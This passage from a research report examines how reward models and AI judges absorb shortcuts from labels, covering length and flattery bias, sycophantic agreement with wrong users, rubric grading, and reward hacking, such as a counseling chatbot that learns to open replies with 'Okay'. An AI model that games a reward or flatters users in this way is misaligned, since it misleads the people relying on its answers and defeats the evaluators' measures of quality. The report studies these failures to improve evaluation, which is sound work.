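The same explanation covers the effect of longer training, which lets a model learn more of the less obvious patterns in its labels. In MultiNLI, those patterns include correct labels on exceptions to the overlap rule, and six passes through the data reduced reliance on the rule. In the weak-to-strong experiments, they include the supervisor's mistakes, and longer training often made students less accurate. Larger students copied fewer of those mistakes, but a small supervisor's mistakes are much harder to predict than reversed labels.

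When the data contain no exceptions to the rule, the labels fit the rule and the truth equally well. Which one a model learns then depends on which is easier for it to learn, and greater size could make either easier. This may be why the results for planted triggers and for Tülu 3 are so mixed.

### When following the labels is correct

Whether a model that follows reversed labels has made a mistake depends on what the user wants. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* scored answers against the ordinary labels, while *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models* scored them against the reversed ones, so a model that follows the examples gets a low score in the first study and a high score in the second. Text-davinci-002's score of 22.5% in the first study would be 77.5% under the second study's method, assuming it always gave one of the two labels.

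A user who consistently labels good reviews "negative" may be using the word in a special way, for instance as a code. If the prompt has no other instructions, the model can reasonably follow the examples. It's less clear what the model should do with Krishna Kumar's prompts, which tell it to identify the sentiment but give examples with reversed labels. Following a planted trigger is more clearly an error, because the examples in Tang and colleagues' prompts all have correct labels and give the model no reason to ignore a review's content.

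Guidelines can also redefine words. Under the ACE rule about static locations, the correct label places Monica Lewinsky in the capital, and a client who wants data in that format needs a model that follows the rule. The citation rule, by contrast, is only a proxy for accuracy. This difference may not be visible from the labels alone, because labelers who follow the guidelines apply both rules consistently.

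How long a rule lasts also depends on whether the model learned it from a prompt or from fine-tuning. Reversed examples in a prompt don't change the model's weights, so they have no effect once a developer removes them. A judge fine-tuned on guideline labels keeps applying what it learned, even when a later user wants the ordinary meaning of "accurate".

### Judges trained on guideline labels

None of these designs fully matches a guideline shortcut, which produces rare exceptions whose labels follow the rule.

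| Design | Exceptions in the data | Effect of larger size | Most similar case for a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on MultiNLI | Rare, with correct labels | Less reliance on the rule | Labelers or experts override the guideline when it fails |
| Planted triggers and Tülu 3 | None | No clear trend | The labeled answers include none on which the guideline fails |
| Reversed labels | Every example, with wrong labels | More reliance on the labels in 2023, no clear trend in newer small models | The guideline gives a word a new meaning |

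Reversed labels exaggerate how quickly a model could pick up a shortcut from a prompt. If one answer in 50 is disputed, a prompt with 32 examples has a 52% chance of containing no disputed answers. A fine-tuning dataset with thousands of labels would contain many, as MultiNLI does. The encouraging HANS results are a reason for concern about guidelines, because a larger model that can learn from a few hundred correct exceptions can probably learn from a few hundred incorrect ones.

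If MultiNLI's guideline had told labelers to mark "entailment" whenever the hypothesis used only words from the premise, and they had obeyed, only 261 of about 393,000 training labels would have been different. Scores on a test set labeled the same way would hardly have changed. But the examples that trained models to stop using the rule would now have supported it. A current model has learned far more about grammar than BERT had and might take longer to adopt the rule, though Tülu 3 shows that even a model with 405 billion parameters can learn accidental patterns.

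Developers could test for this with their own version of HANS. For the citation rule, they could take answers that experts have checked for accuracy and make two copies of each, one with a citation and one without. They should look at both the score on answers that fit the rule and the score on answers that break it. Otherwise, a judge that has only become more reluctant to answer "accurate", as BERT-base did with "entailment", could seem to have learned to recognize false claims.

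## Reward models trained on human preferences

In tests like HANS, researchers know which label is right. But people who compare chatbot answers usually record only which one they prefer, and a reward model learns to predict those choices. If labelers favor long answers or answers that agree with them, the model can learn that preference just as it might learn a simplified rule from annotation guidelines, even if nobody wrote it down.

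### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually fit reward models with the 1952 Bradley-Terry model, as WebGPT's developers did. It calculates the probability that a labeler prefers one answer to another as P = 1 / (1 + e^−(difference in scores)). Training minimizes −ln(P), where P is the probability the model gave to the answer the labeler chose (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025, *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*). If the model scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.2, it gives A a 69% chance of being chosen. Its loss is 0.37 if the labeler picked A and 1.17 if the labeler picked B. Training also pushes the scores more than twice as hard if the labeler picked B.

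A reward model trained with this formula can turn a mild preference into a strict one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set. When only one answer was formatted as a list, labelers chose it 65.5% of the time. If the answers were otherwise equal, a reward model would fit these choices best by giving lists a bonus of ln(0.655 / 0.345), or 0.64 points. The list would then always get the higher score, so a chatbot trained to maximize the score would have a reason to use lists everywhere.

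Comparisons also don't show why labelers chose an answer. If the better answers in a dataset are usually the longer ones, a score based on length may fit the comparisons about as well as a score based on quality. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that collecting more comparisons doesn't remove this ambiguity.

### What labelers are asked to prefer

The instructions given to labelers for a preference dataset can be very broad. For Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, crowd workers chose the more helpful of two answers as if they had written the question themselves. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users vote on answers from different chatbots. Labelers may favor answers that agree with the user, even though they weren't asked to in either case.

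*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to rate how far each answer in three datasets agreed with the user, then checked whether people had chosen the answer that agreed more.

| Dataset | Who compared the answers | Chosen answer more agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | More agreeable answer won, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
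| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | 28.4% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The preference for agreement was weak and often strongest where the user was right. The datasets differed most when agreement was inappropriate. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, it favored the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the tasks put people in different roles. A Chatbot Arena voter may pick whatever they personally like, while Community Alignment may encourage people to think about values. But the datasets have different labelers, questions and answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions.

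Labelers can have good reasons for preferring longer answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people tend to value thorough explanations with supporting evidence, and users sometimes ask for more detail. A reward model that ignored length completely might therefore be wrong too. One way to distinguish length from quality is to have labelers rate them separately. Labelers did this for HelpSteer2, a dataset that Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) used in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They gave each answer a rating for correctness, another for verbosity, and so on, so developers can decide later how much each should count.

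### What reward models memorize and what they generalize

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied which choices a reward model can predict from general patterns and which it has only memorized from training. They used two datasets. PRISM has about 57,900 pairs from nearly 1,400 people in 38 countries, who rated answers from 21 chatbots on a scale of 1 to 100. The English part of Community Alignment has about 137,000 pairs from roughly 770 people in India and the United States, who picked the best of four answers from a single chatbot.

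For each dataset, the team trained the same 1-billion-parameter model on 25 different subsets. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. They kept all of a person's choices together, so a model couldn't learn someone's taste from one pair and apply it to another that was supposed to be new. They then calculated:

memorization = average P(person's choice) after training on the pair − average P(person's choice) without it

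If the models assign a 95% probability to a person's choice when trained on the pair and 35% when trained without it, memorization is 0.60. If they assign 95% either way, memorization is zero, because they could predict the choice from other pairs.

The team measured 84 features of the answers, such as length, politeness and emotion, and added information about the people and the chatbots. A small neural network used these data to predict how well the reward models did on each pair. It explained between a third and two-thirds of the variation, depending on dataset and measure.

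The reward models memorized easy pairs. When a person strongly preferred one answer, training on that pair made the models much more confident in predicting the choice, but the strength of the preference helped much less with new pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this wasteful because an ideal model would use general rules for obvious cases and memorize only difficult ones. In PRISM, the training method partly explains the result, since it was designed to produce larger score differences where people's ratings were further apart. But the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the models had no ratings to learn from.

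The reward models also learned cues specific to each dataset. In PRISM, the best predictor of memorization was which chatbot had written the answers. The models were not given the chatbots' names, so they must have learned differences in style. They favored the chatbots that people usually favored, and did much worse on new pairs in which someone had chosen a less popular chatbot's answer. In Community Alignment, they did poorly on new pairs from people with no more than a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these people's English or choice of topics, but almost all of them were recruited in a second round.

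On new pairs, the models relied too much on length, complexity and compliance with the request. They did well when the person had chosen the longer answer and badly when the person had chosen the shorter one. They also had to memorize cases in which people preferred a refusal. A separate analysis that didn't start from a list of features gave a similar result for PRISM. In the most heavily memorized pairs, the chosen answer was often very brief, sometimes a single word. Agreement with the user had little effect overall.

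In MultiNLI, a few hundred correct exceptions helped larger models abandon the overlap rule. These reward models also saw many exceptions to the length rule, but they seem to have memorized the exceptions individually and kept the rule. Learning when a short answer is better may be harder than learning who paid whom. The long training may also have contributed. The models made three passes through the data, but their accuracy on new pairs peaked after the first, then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment.

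Verhoeven and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, with each pair appearing in eight of ten subsets. The larger model memorized slightly more and was hardly better on new pairs. The two models' memorization scores were strongly correlated, and the same kinds of features mattered most in both. The team treats this only as a check on the main results and draws no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters. All of these results are correlational, so they don't prove that length itself caused a model's choice.

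### Biases that people share and biases they don't

A reward model that favors lists may be correctly predicting what people prefer. To find out when a model's bias goes beyond people's own, Bharadwaj and colleagues made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, by rewriting answers to be longer, more list-like, more full of jargon, more flattering or vaguer. On 100 pairs per feature, they compared the choices of four reward models (2 billion to 27 billion parameters) with the majority vote of three people.

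The reward models were about as biased towards lists as people were. On average, they chose the list in 89.5% of pairs and disagreed with the majority of people on only about 13%. But they favored jargon and vagueness far more than people did, and disagreed with the majority on over half of those pairs.

Flattery falls in between. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often, so by that measure they had no excess bias. Yet they disagreed with people on 40.6% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. The reward models had learned roughly how often people choose the flattering answer, but little about when they do.

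Some of the excess probably arises because training turns mild preferences into strict ones. When only one answer in the training data had jargon, labelers chose it 54.4% of the time. That would justify a bonus of only 0.18 points, but even a small bonus decides every comparison between otherwise equal answers. Jargon may also accompany real expertise in ordinary answers, whereas the rewritten answers had the jargon without the expertise.

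The people who judged the rewritten pairs were not the labelers who produced the training data, so a difference between their judgments and the models' could partly come from differences between these people and the labelers.

### Do larger reward models rely less on shortcuts?

Early evidence suggested that larger language models are more sycophantic, meaning they agree excessively with users. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's stated views. Later results are mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that the Perez team's finding of sycophancy in pretrained models did not replicate on OpenAI's models, and that a study of 17 language models found larger models more resistant. In *SyPS* (2026), a model with 70 billion parameters was the least sensitive to social cues, but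 models with 7 to 14 billion varied widely.

Those studies tested chatbots, but *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models directly. It added a user's suggested answer to questions that each model could already judge correctly.

| Reward model | Parameters | Sided with the user when the user was wrong | Sided with the user when the user was right |
|---|---|---|---|
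| Skywork-Qwen | 0.6 billion | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen | 8 billion | 24% | 96% |
| Skywork-Llama | 8 billion | 31% | 89% |
| AllenAI-Llama | 8 billion | 58% | Over 99% |

The two Skywork-Qwen models were trained the same way, so comparing them best shows the effect of size. The larger one was less easily misled by a user who was wrong and more likely to accept one who was right. But the three 8-billion-parameter models differed from each other more than these two did, ranging from 24% to 58%, so the base model and the training data can matter more than size.

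Training data also seem to determine the direction of length bias. Fein and colleagues had a language model expand correct answers to math problems from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model, DeBERTa, was no better than chance at telling correct answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it usually chose the correct answers once they were expanded. Several newer models were more likely to choose a wrong answer when the correct one was long. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

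*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same preference data. On easy items from the RM-Bench benchmark, where superficial cues are a better guide, the smaller model scored 91.3% and the larger one 90.3%. On hard items, where they are less reliable, the models scored 41.3% and 49.8%. The smaller model's score is below the 50% expected from guessing, so it probably followed misleading cues. The larger model was less affected by them but still scored only at chance. It could also read longer texts during training, so its size may not explain all of the difference.

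*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of model sizes, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. It trained the models on 15 million pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, using users' votes as labels. Larger models got steadily better at rejecting answers that were well written but false, incomplete or irrelevant. They also improved on more of the tests with objectively correct answers, but size made no clear difference on tests that measured agreement with people's or an AI's preferences.

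Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to style. Their larger models were more neutral about style, while some of the preference tests favored longer or richer answers. A model that stopped rewarding style could therefore judge better without scoring higher, just as the truth-tracking judge lost points on labels made under the citation rule.

The source of the labels also had a large effect. When the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs labeled by Stack Exchange votes, the model's accuracy on RM-Bench was 72.5%. It was about 61% when they used the same number of pairs from Reddit or Quora instead.

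Larger reward models generally seem to rely less on superficial features in tests where the right answer is known. This fits the results for inference models, since many preference labels are correct even when a shortcut would give the wrong answer. It is weaker evidence about datasets in which labelers consistently follow a rule. The small difference between Verhoeven and colleagues' two models also suggests that more parameters alone may not help.

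### Removing a bias

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models with counterfactual examples. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a certain bias, such as vagueness, and rewrote the rejected answer to add it. The original chosen answer was still labeled as better, so the new pairs taught the model that vagueness doesn't improve an answer.

Training on such pairs reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had not favored lists or flattery more than people did, so training them to favor these less overcorrected. Developers therefore need to know whether a model's bias is stronger than people's before they try to remove it.

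*DynaCF* instead gives less weight to training pairs whose scores depend heavily on surface features such as formatting and wordiness. During training, it removes these features from the chosen answer and checks how much the model's score changes. This raised accuracy on the hard RM-Bench items from 41.3% to 50.0% for the smaller model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the larger one. When the team calculated the weights only once, before training, the smaller model did worse than with no weights, because at that point it had not yet learned the shortcuts that the weights were meant to counter.

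Some biases are harder than others to separate from good judgment. Fein and colleagues reduced length bias by removing a single direction from a reward model's internal activity. When they tried the same method on the bias toward agreeing with the user, they couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a chatbot with a reward model and added a penalty for length. Its answers got shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem appeared without the penalty. They reviewed 30 published remedies and found that none had enough reported evidence to rule out such a shift. They advise testing a corrected reward model on the answers of a chatbot optimized against it, and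 tracking several biases at once.

Expert labelers don't prevent these problems. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained a counseling chatbot with a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising, but the chatbot's score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. By the end, about 60% of its replies began with "Okay". They also trained a story-writing model with a reward model based on readers' preferences, and almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic". Probably no psychologist or reader wanted these habits. When another language model spotted such habits during training and wrote penalties for them, the final counseling score rose to 3.80.

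### Finding labels that follow a different standard

Developers could also look for the labels that cause a bias. Influence functions estimate how a model would change if one training label counted slightly more. Min and colleagues used them to estimate whether each label made a reward model better or worse on a small set of trusted comparisons.

To test the method, they took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and changed 6.56% of the labels to favor the longer answer. The trusted set contained comparisons in which the better answer was short. The method ranked a random changed label above a random unchanged one 80% of the time. For labels changed to favor flattery, the figure was 71%. Guessing would give 50%, and the other statistical methods they tried reached about 60%.

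The method also found errors in the original data. Of the 100 real labels that looked most harmful in the length test, human reviewers judged 47 to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. This gives some support to Christiano and colleagues' idea of rechecking the most influential labels. Labels that follow a shortcut may each have only a small effect, but they can still stand out because they all push the model in the same wrong direction.

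Min and colleagues then simulated an expert, Alice, and a non-expert, Bob, who gave different weights to the same four ratings from HelpSteer2. Alice's formula was:

score = 1.04 × correctness + 0.46 × coherence + 0.47 × complexity − 0.33 × verbosity

Suppose one answer is a point more correct than another and two points less wordy. Alice scores the first answer 1.70 points higher. If Bob used the same formula but gave verbosity a weight of +1, he would score it 0.96 points lower and choose the other answer.

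Bob labeled 8,218 pairs and Alice only 432. Influence functions identified which of Bob's labels helped or hurt the reward model's predictions of Alice's choices, and his weights were then adjusted to match the helpful ones. Averaged over five versions of Bob, his agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, while the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%. About 50 of Alice's labels were enough to adjust the weights accurately.

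Real experts and non-experts would also disagree about how correct an answer is, which the simulation rules out. The trusted examples must also resemble the training data. When the team used trusted examples from HelpSteer2 to look for length bias in HH-RLHF, the detection rate fell from 80% to 62%. Influence functions, like trust functions, need trusted examples that don't follow the flawed guideline.

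### Why a written rule is hard to tell from taste

If a guideline tells labelers to prefer detailed answers, and they like detailed answers anyway, the labels won't show whether they were following the guideline or their own taste. Most of these studies use datasets in which everyone received the same instructions, so they can't compare labels made under different instructions. Reward models are also often trained on a mixture of datasets, which makes it harder to trace a bias to any one guideline.

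Using people's preferences as the standard doesn't solve this. In the weak-to-strong experiments on ChatGPT's reward-modeling data, any shortcut the labelers shared counted as correct. Bharadwaj and colleagues told their human judges to pay close attention to content and formatting, which may have encouraged the judges to choose lists and made the reward models' preference for lists look closer to people's own preferences than it was.

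A bias may not come from the labels. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked three families of language models through training and found that the pretrained versions often gave in to users who were wrong. Preference training reduced this in two families and increased it by 3.3 percentage points in the third. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that optimizing a chatbot against a reward model increases sycophancy when flattering answers are overrepresented among the chatbot's highest-scoring ones. Whether they are depends on both the reward model and the chatbot, which could explain such differences between families.

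An experiment could separate the effect of instructions from labelers' own taste by giving similar people the same pairs under different instructions, as Balagopalan and colleagues did for rule violations. If labelers chose the list 65.5% of the time under the usual instructions and 55% of the time when told to ignore formatting, the reward model's bonus for lists would fall from 0.64 points to 0.20, so the instructions would account for 0.44 points. The remaining 0.20 could reflect taste or a real advantage of lists. To tell those apart, researchers would need a measure that doesn't depend on preferences, such as how well readers understand each version.

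## Judges that are given the rules in writing

A reward model has to infer what people value from their choices. Many current judges instead read a rubric, a list of written criteria, and grade each answer against it. The rules these judges are told to follow are explicit, but a judge may still misapply them, and the rules may be a poor measure of quality.

### How rubric grading works

For each criterion, the judge reads the question, the answer and the criterion, and decides whether the answer meets it. Each criterion has a weight, and the score is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

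score = sum of the weights of criteria met / sum of all weights

Some rubrics also subtract points for faults. Developers use these scores to compare chatbots and, increasingly, as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Suppose a user asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets. One answer warns that ibuprofen can make such tablets less effective, advises her not to combine them unless her pharmacist agrees, and cites no source. Another says the combination is perfectly safe, cites a page about ibuprofen for headaches, and suggests asking a pharmacist if she has questions.

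| Criterion | Weight | Careful answer | Careless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says clearly what she should do | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Cites a medical source | 3 | No | Yes |
| Mentions a doctor or pharmacist | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Score | | 7/10 | 10/10 |

The careless answer could harm her, but it meets every criterion. The judge has made no mistake, because none of the criteria requires the advice to be correct.

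This also happens with real rubrics. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. A rubric written by a language model checked the arithmetic. An answer that assumed a 3% rate passed, and one that asked for the missing rate failed. The human-written rubric required the answer to point out that the rate was missing, which reversed the verdict.

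### Do stronger models apply criteria more exactly?

Mostly yes, although the best models are now hard to tell apart. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, collected 3,486 yes/no decisions about whether a chatbot's answer met one criterion. They report balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met and unmet criteria, so guessing scores 50%. On the easier decisions, larger models did clearly better:

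| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 63.8% (8 billion parameters) | 82.9% (70 billion) |
| Qwen2.5 | 65.2% (7 billion) | 76.6% (32 billion) |
| Qwen3 | 81.7% (8 billion) | 89.9% (235 billion) |

On the harder decisions, GPT-4o scored 56.0%, GPT-4.1 63.1%, GPT-5.1 72.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 83.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, slightly below the older GPT-4o, so newer models were not always better.

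The correct labels also came from language models. Four models voted, and OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 settled the hard cases, where the four kept disagreeing. People agreed with 85% of a sample of the labels, so a judge that always matched those people would score only about 85%. The top scorer on the hard set, at 84.8%, was o3, which had helped write the labels.

Scores also depend on how the judge is prompted. GPT-4.1 scored 82.2% when it checked one criterion at a time and 70.4% when it checked the whole list at once, with reasoning in both cases.

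In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used human labels and much longer material. Judges checked research reports of about 7,100 tokens (short pieces of text) and records of coding agents at work that averaged 49,400 tokens.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 88.1% | 71.6% |
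| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | 89.8% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | 89.3% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best models of spring 2026 were therefore about as exact as people. Within the Qwen3.5 family, size made little difference on reports and a modest difference on coding records.

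In most of the remaining errors, judges either accepted partial evidence as full compliance or added requirements that the criterion didn't contain. In one simplified example, the criterion was that an assistant must not reveal its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to share a password but quoted the hidden rule against sharing it. The judge passed it for protecting the password, which was good behavior but not what the criterion required.

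Zhang and colleagues tested whether judges could pick the better answer in 1,147 difficult pairs. In many pairs, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. The judges worked without a rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, or with one that people had written from the question alone.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
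| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

GPT-4o-mini was the least accurate judge with human rubrics, but the other four were within three points of each other, and Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse than the cheaper Flash. Some errors came from applying the rubrics poorly. One judge noted that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, but chose it anyway because its explanation was better. In another case, both answers met every criterion, so the judge made up a new criterion to break the tie.

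### Does exact application bring scores closer to quality?

A judge that applies a rule perfectly is only as accurate as the rule. The citation rule in the first section gives the true verdict on 85% of answers. If a judge misapplies it at random on some of them, then:

accuracy = 0.85 × share applied correctly + 0.15 × share misapplied

A judge that applies the rule correctly 60% of the time is 57% accurate. Its accuracy rises to 78% if it applies the rule correctly 90% of the time, and to 85% if it always does. To exceed 85%, it would have to break the rule when the rule is wrong.

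In *RubricBench*, all five judges' agreement with people's preferences was at least 22 points higher with human rubrics than with their own, which shows that good criteria can help greatly. A study of legal work gives a much less favorable result.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted answers whose quality they knew without relying on rubrics or preferences. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to complete 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate) by varying its depth, precision, judgment and three other features. For some tasks, 51 lawyers then scored each version with a rubric written by legal experts, and for others they compared two versions and picked the better one.

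| | Rubric | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the intended better version won | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The correlations differ more than the percentages because a correlation combines all the judgments on a task, so a small but consistent preference produces the right order.

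The rubrics rarely separated the versions. When Yang and colleagues compared scores on individual criteria across quality levels, about three-quarters were ties. Experienced lawyers applied the criteria, so weak judges can't explain the ties. GPT-5.4 and all eight models in a wider test also recovered the intended order better by comparing versions directly than by scoring them with the rubrics.

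But the intended better version was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. To test the effect of length, the researchers had lawyers repeat 300 comparisons after replacing the lower-quality version with one longer than the excellent version. The excellent version's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length helped it before as much as it hurt it afterwards:

50% + quality effect + length effect = 70.3%

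50% + quality effect − length effect = 43.7%

The quality effect is then 7.0 points, and the length effect is 13.3 points, about two-thirds of the original advantage. With length balanced, the excellent version would win 57.0% of the time, not far above the rubrics' 54.2%, although the two figures cover different pairs. Longer legal work may be better because it covers more, and the rewritten versions may have differed in more than length. The study is therefore good evidence that these rubrics missed the intended differences, but weaker evidence that the lawyers' preferences reflected quality.

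The two studies probably disagree because they test different things. Many pairs in *RubricBench* contain an answer that fails to do something essential, such as admit that a request is impossible, and a judge can catch that with a checklist. The legal versions are all attempts at the same task and differ in the quality of their reasoning, which is harder to write down as yes/no criteria.

### When the labelers follow rules that nobody wrote down

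So far, this report has covered the risk that a judge learns a rule instead of the truth. A judge that is given the written rules can also follow them where the labelers did not.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave the same written criteria to three ordinary language models (from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek) and two "decision models" (Jev and Decider). The decision models return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. The researchers compared about 5,000 verdicts from each model with human labels, on material ranging from chemistry answers to chatbot conversations.

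One set consisted of 258 essays by English learners. Two trained raters had scored each essay from 1 to 5 for grammar, vocabulary and four other traits. Jev matched the human label only 13.4% of the time, and 99.5% of its errors were below the label, whereas careless rating would have put errors both above and below it.

Jev ranked the essays well. Its scores correlated with the raters' average at 0.48, about as well as one rater's correlated with the other's, but it seems to have used a different scale. When Rao and Callison-Burch added one level to every score afterwards, exact agreement rose to between 47% and 60%, depending on the judge, compared with 51% for a human rater. Part of the gap arises because they rounded half-levels in the labels up, but the scores from Jev and the language models were also well below the unrounded averages.

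They suspect that the human raters followed an unwritten convention. The grammar scale distinguishes "many", "some" and "minimal" errors but doesn't say how many errors count as "some". Raters trained on essays by learners in grades 8 to 12 would know what is normal for that group. A judge given only the written scale, which describes level 5 as "native-like facility", might compare the essays with native writing and give them lower scores.

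In other cases the judges look more accurate than the labels. One answer claimed that an SD card doesn't need a power supply. Two of three crowd workers rated it entirely accurate, while all three language models and Jev rated it partially accurate, as the written criterion required. In another dataset, labels for "correctness" almost matched those for overall helpfulness (correlation 0.94). When a judge scores poorly against human labels, it may therefore lack a sensible convention, or the labelers may have ignored the criterion.

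This explanation is tentative. No experiment changed the criteria or gave the judges the raters' training, and the judges may instead share a tendency to give few high marks. Decider also read the same text, yet it matched the essay labels 51.0% of the time, almost as often as a human rater, and its developers have disclosed nothing that explains this result.

The judges also tended to be wrong on the same items. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, the language models repeated its wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated it 94.8% of the time. Combining the judges' votes didn't reliably beat the best single judge. Human raters had often disagreed on these items, so some of the "errors" may be matters of opinion.

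Peng and colleagues found much less overlap. Their three leading judges shared only 16% to 21% of their errors. The two studies measured overlap differently, and Peng and colleagues had also removed ambiguous criteria before they began. Vague wording may be one reason different judges make the same mistake, and if so, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

### Small judges and another model's labels

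Using a large model to apply a rubric thousands of times is expensive, so developers also train small judges to imitate a larger one. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters against GPT-4o's verdicts. They either asked each model for a verdict or trained a probe on its internal activity. The table shows weighted agreement with GPT-4o on general questions.

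| Qwen3 model | Written verdict | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 37.0% | 80.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.8% | 87.5% |
| 4 billion | 79.0% | 91.3% |
| 8 billion | 88.8% | 91.4% |

Larger models agreed more with GPT-4o, and the probes found much more information in the small models than their written verdicts showed. But the probes learned what counts as meeting a criterion from GPT-4o's labels. A judge built on these probes can therefore pick up GPT-4o's habits even when it is given the written criterion, just as a reward model picks up people's habits.

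Members of the research team reviewed 600 of GPT-4o's decisions on 100 answers and agreed with 90.9% of the decisions by weight. The disagreements were concentrated in softer criteria such as completeness, specificity and clarity, where a judge is most likely to need a convention. Xie and colleagues describe GPT-4o's labels as a practical target, not as human ground truth.

Scoring a small judge by its agreement with GPT-4o doesn't show whether it repeats GPT-4o's mistakes or corrects them. A probe that copied every GPT-4o decision, including the mistakes, would score 100%. The largest probe scores 91.4%. If the reviewers were right and their figure holds for the whole test, the probe's accuracy could be anywhere from about 82%, if GPT-4o was right in every disagreement, to about 99%, if GPT-4o was wrong in every one.

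Agreement with GPT-4o also didn't predict which judge would be most useful. On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter probe matched GPT-4o more closely than the 1.7-billion-parameter probe did. But the chatbot trained with the larger probe as its reward model scored 0.506, while the one trained with the smaller probe scored 0.643. The larger probe gave nearly the same high reward to more answers, which may have left the chatbot less to learn from.

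GPT-4o also graded these chatbots, so the scores alone can't show whether they improved or just learned to write answers that GPT-4o scores highly. Two other checks suggest some real improvement. In a blind comparison, human reviewers preferred the better chatbot to its untrained version in 72 of 100 cases, and the better chatbot's accuracy on a separate multiple-choice science test rose from 33.5% to 38.8%.

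### Correcting a written rule and a learned one

If the ibuprofen rubric rewards irrelevant citations, anyone who reads it can see the problem. A developer can change "cites a medical source" to "cites a medical source that supports its advice", and the judge will use the new wording on the next answer. Correcting a judge trained on labels takes longer because someone first has to discover that it favors citations. Then the developer has to collect better labels, retrain the judge and check that no other bias has grown, as can happen with reward models.

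A written rule also takes effect faster. In the earlier Bayesian calculation, a learner that strongly favored the truth needed about 350 labels before it switched to the citation rule. A judge that reads the rule can follow it from the first answer. A more capable judge will usually follow it more exactly, so a larger share of its errors comes from the rubric. If developers use the scores as rewards, the chatbot can learn the shortcut too, and editing the rubric afterwards won't remove it from the chatbot.

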